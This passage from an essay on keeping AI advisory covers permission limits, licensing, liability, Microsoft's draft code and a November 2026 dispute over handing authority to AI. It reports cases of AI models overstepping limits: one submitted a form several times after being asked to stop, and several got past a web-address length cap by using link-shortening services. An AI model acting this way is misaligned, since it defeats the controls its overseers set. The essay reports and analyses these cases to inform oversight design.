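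Anthropic's cases suggest how to draw such limits. Haiku's instructions on the police page forbade it to log in or share personal information but didn't mention submitting forms. A list of permitted actions would have ruled that out. Instructions aren't enough by themselves, though. In another test, the user asked Haiku to stop before the final submission, but it submitted the form several times because it expected one more confirmation page. Software that blocked the submit button would have prevented this. Software limits can also fail. Several Claude models used free link-shortening services to get around a cap on the length of web addresses, which Anthropic had imposed partly to block unwanted actions.

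The permissions people give an AI also tend to widen. OpenAI says that Dots have become less likely to ask for permission the user has already given, while still checking before important actions. This is sensible, since people who get 50 requests a day will probably stop reading them. But the company decides which actions are important, and each new permission seems reasonable on its own. Advanced chess went through similar stages before the players had little left to do.

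### What could keep a system there

Governments could require a licence before an AI acts in certain areas, much as they license doctors and drivers. An unlicensed system could then explain a prescription but not issue one. Outsiders could check whether the rule was being followed, an advantage Byrnes also saw in a ban on acting. The obvious way round the rule is to hire someone like the council officer, so that an agent counts as advisory in law. Inspectors could test for this by slipping 20 known mistakes into the recommendations and counting how many the officer catches, which would make it fairly clear whether she was reading them.

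Liability would give firms a financial reason to keep a person making decisions when an agent's mistakes are expensive. Suppose letting an agent decide saves a firm $5 of staff time per decision, and the agent makes one harmful mistake in 1,000 that a careful person would have caught. If the firm must pay for the harm, it will keep the person as long as the average mistake costs more than $5,000. If the agent improves to one mistake in 10,000, the threshold rises to $50,000. Agents therefore get more freedom as they get safer, which seems right for ordinary losses. But liability fails for a disaster that costs more than the firm owns, because the firm can't lose more than that. And if only the person who approves a decision is liable, firms will have a reason to keep an approver but not to make sure the approver reads what they approve.

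Companies can also set rules for their own models. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct* (2026) describes a draft code that Microsoft published in September. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown, and they must fail a task when the only alternative is to work around the rules. This last rule addresses the persistence that Anthropic found. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but it plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027. The code would make agents easier to control, but it wouldn't keep any system advisory, and it doesn't bind Microsoft's competitors.

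### The November 2026 dispute

Some people in the industry think that keeping AI in an advisory role would be a mistake. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 25 November 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. Their reasoning resembles the argument that once self-driving software is known to crash less often than people do, more people will die if humans keep driving.

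Rival executives objected. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI*, Sam Altman of OpenAI called losing control of the future in exchange for a cure for cancer a terrible sales pitch. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, he and Greg Brockman proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

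Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to suggest that he favoured a surrender. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces his reply, in which he distinguishes governing a society from automating a task such as driving a car or designing a drug. He thinks handing government to AI would be a terrible idea even if AI governed more efficiently, because people would lose legitimacy and self-determination. His view on automating tasks is mixed, and he accused some rivals of repeating slogans such as "AI should be just a tool" while selling much the same products. The accusation had some basis, since Meta and OpenAI had both launched agents that autumn. But Mills also lists earlier remarks by Amodei that blur this distinction, including one that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI.

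The comparison with cars works where people agree on the aim and can count the results, as with reducing crashes, which almost everyone wants. A town dividing its river water between farmers and everyone else has no such agreed measure, and a system that made the decision would be settling a value conflict on the town's behalf. Amodei's distinction between tasks and government roughly matches this difference, though many tasks, such as deciding who gets housing support, involve both countable results and value conflicts.

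Barak also wants people to keep control of AI. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Zvi summarises Barak's current proposal, which is to use AI systems to monitor other AI systems and keep any misaligned ones from becoming dangerously capable. The proposal would need a cap on the rate of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set one. Zvi concludes that the only workable alternative to a handover is not to build superintelligence.

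None of these leaders proposes limiting AI to advice in general, though Amodei comes close in the case of government. He would have AI collect citizens' opinions, find common ground and suggest compromises, and leave the decisions to people. That arrangement would depend on officials and voters reading what the AI gave them.
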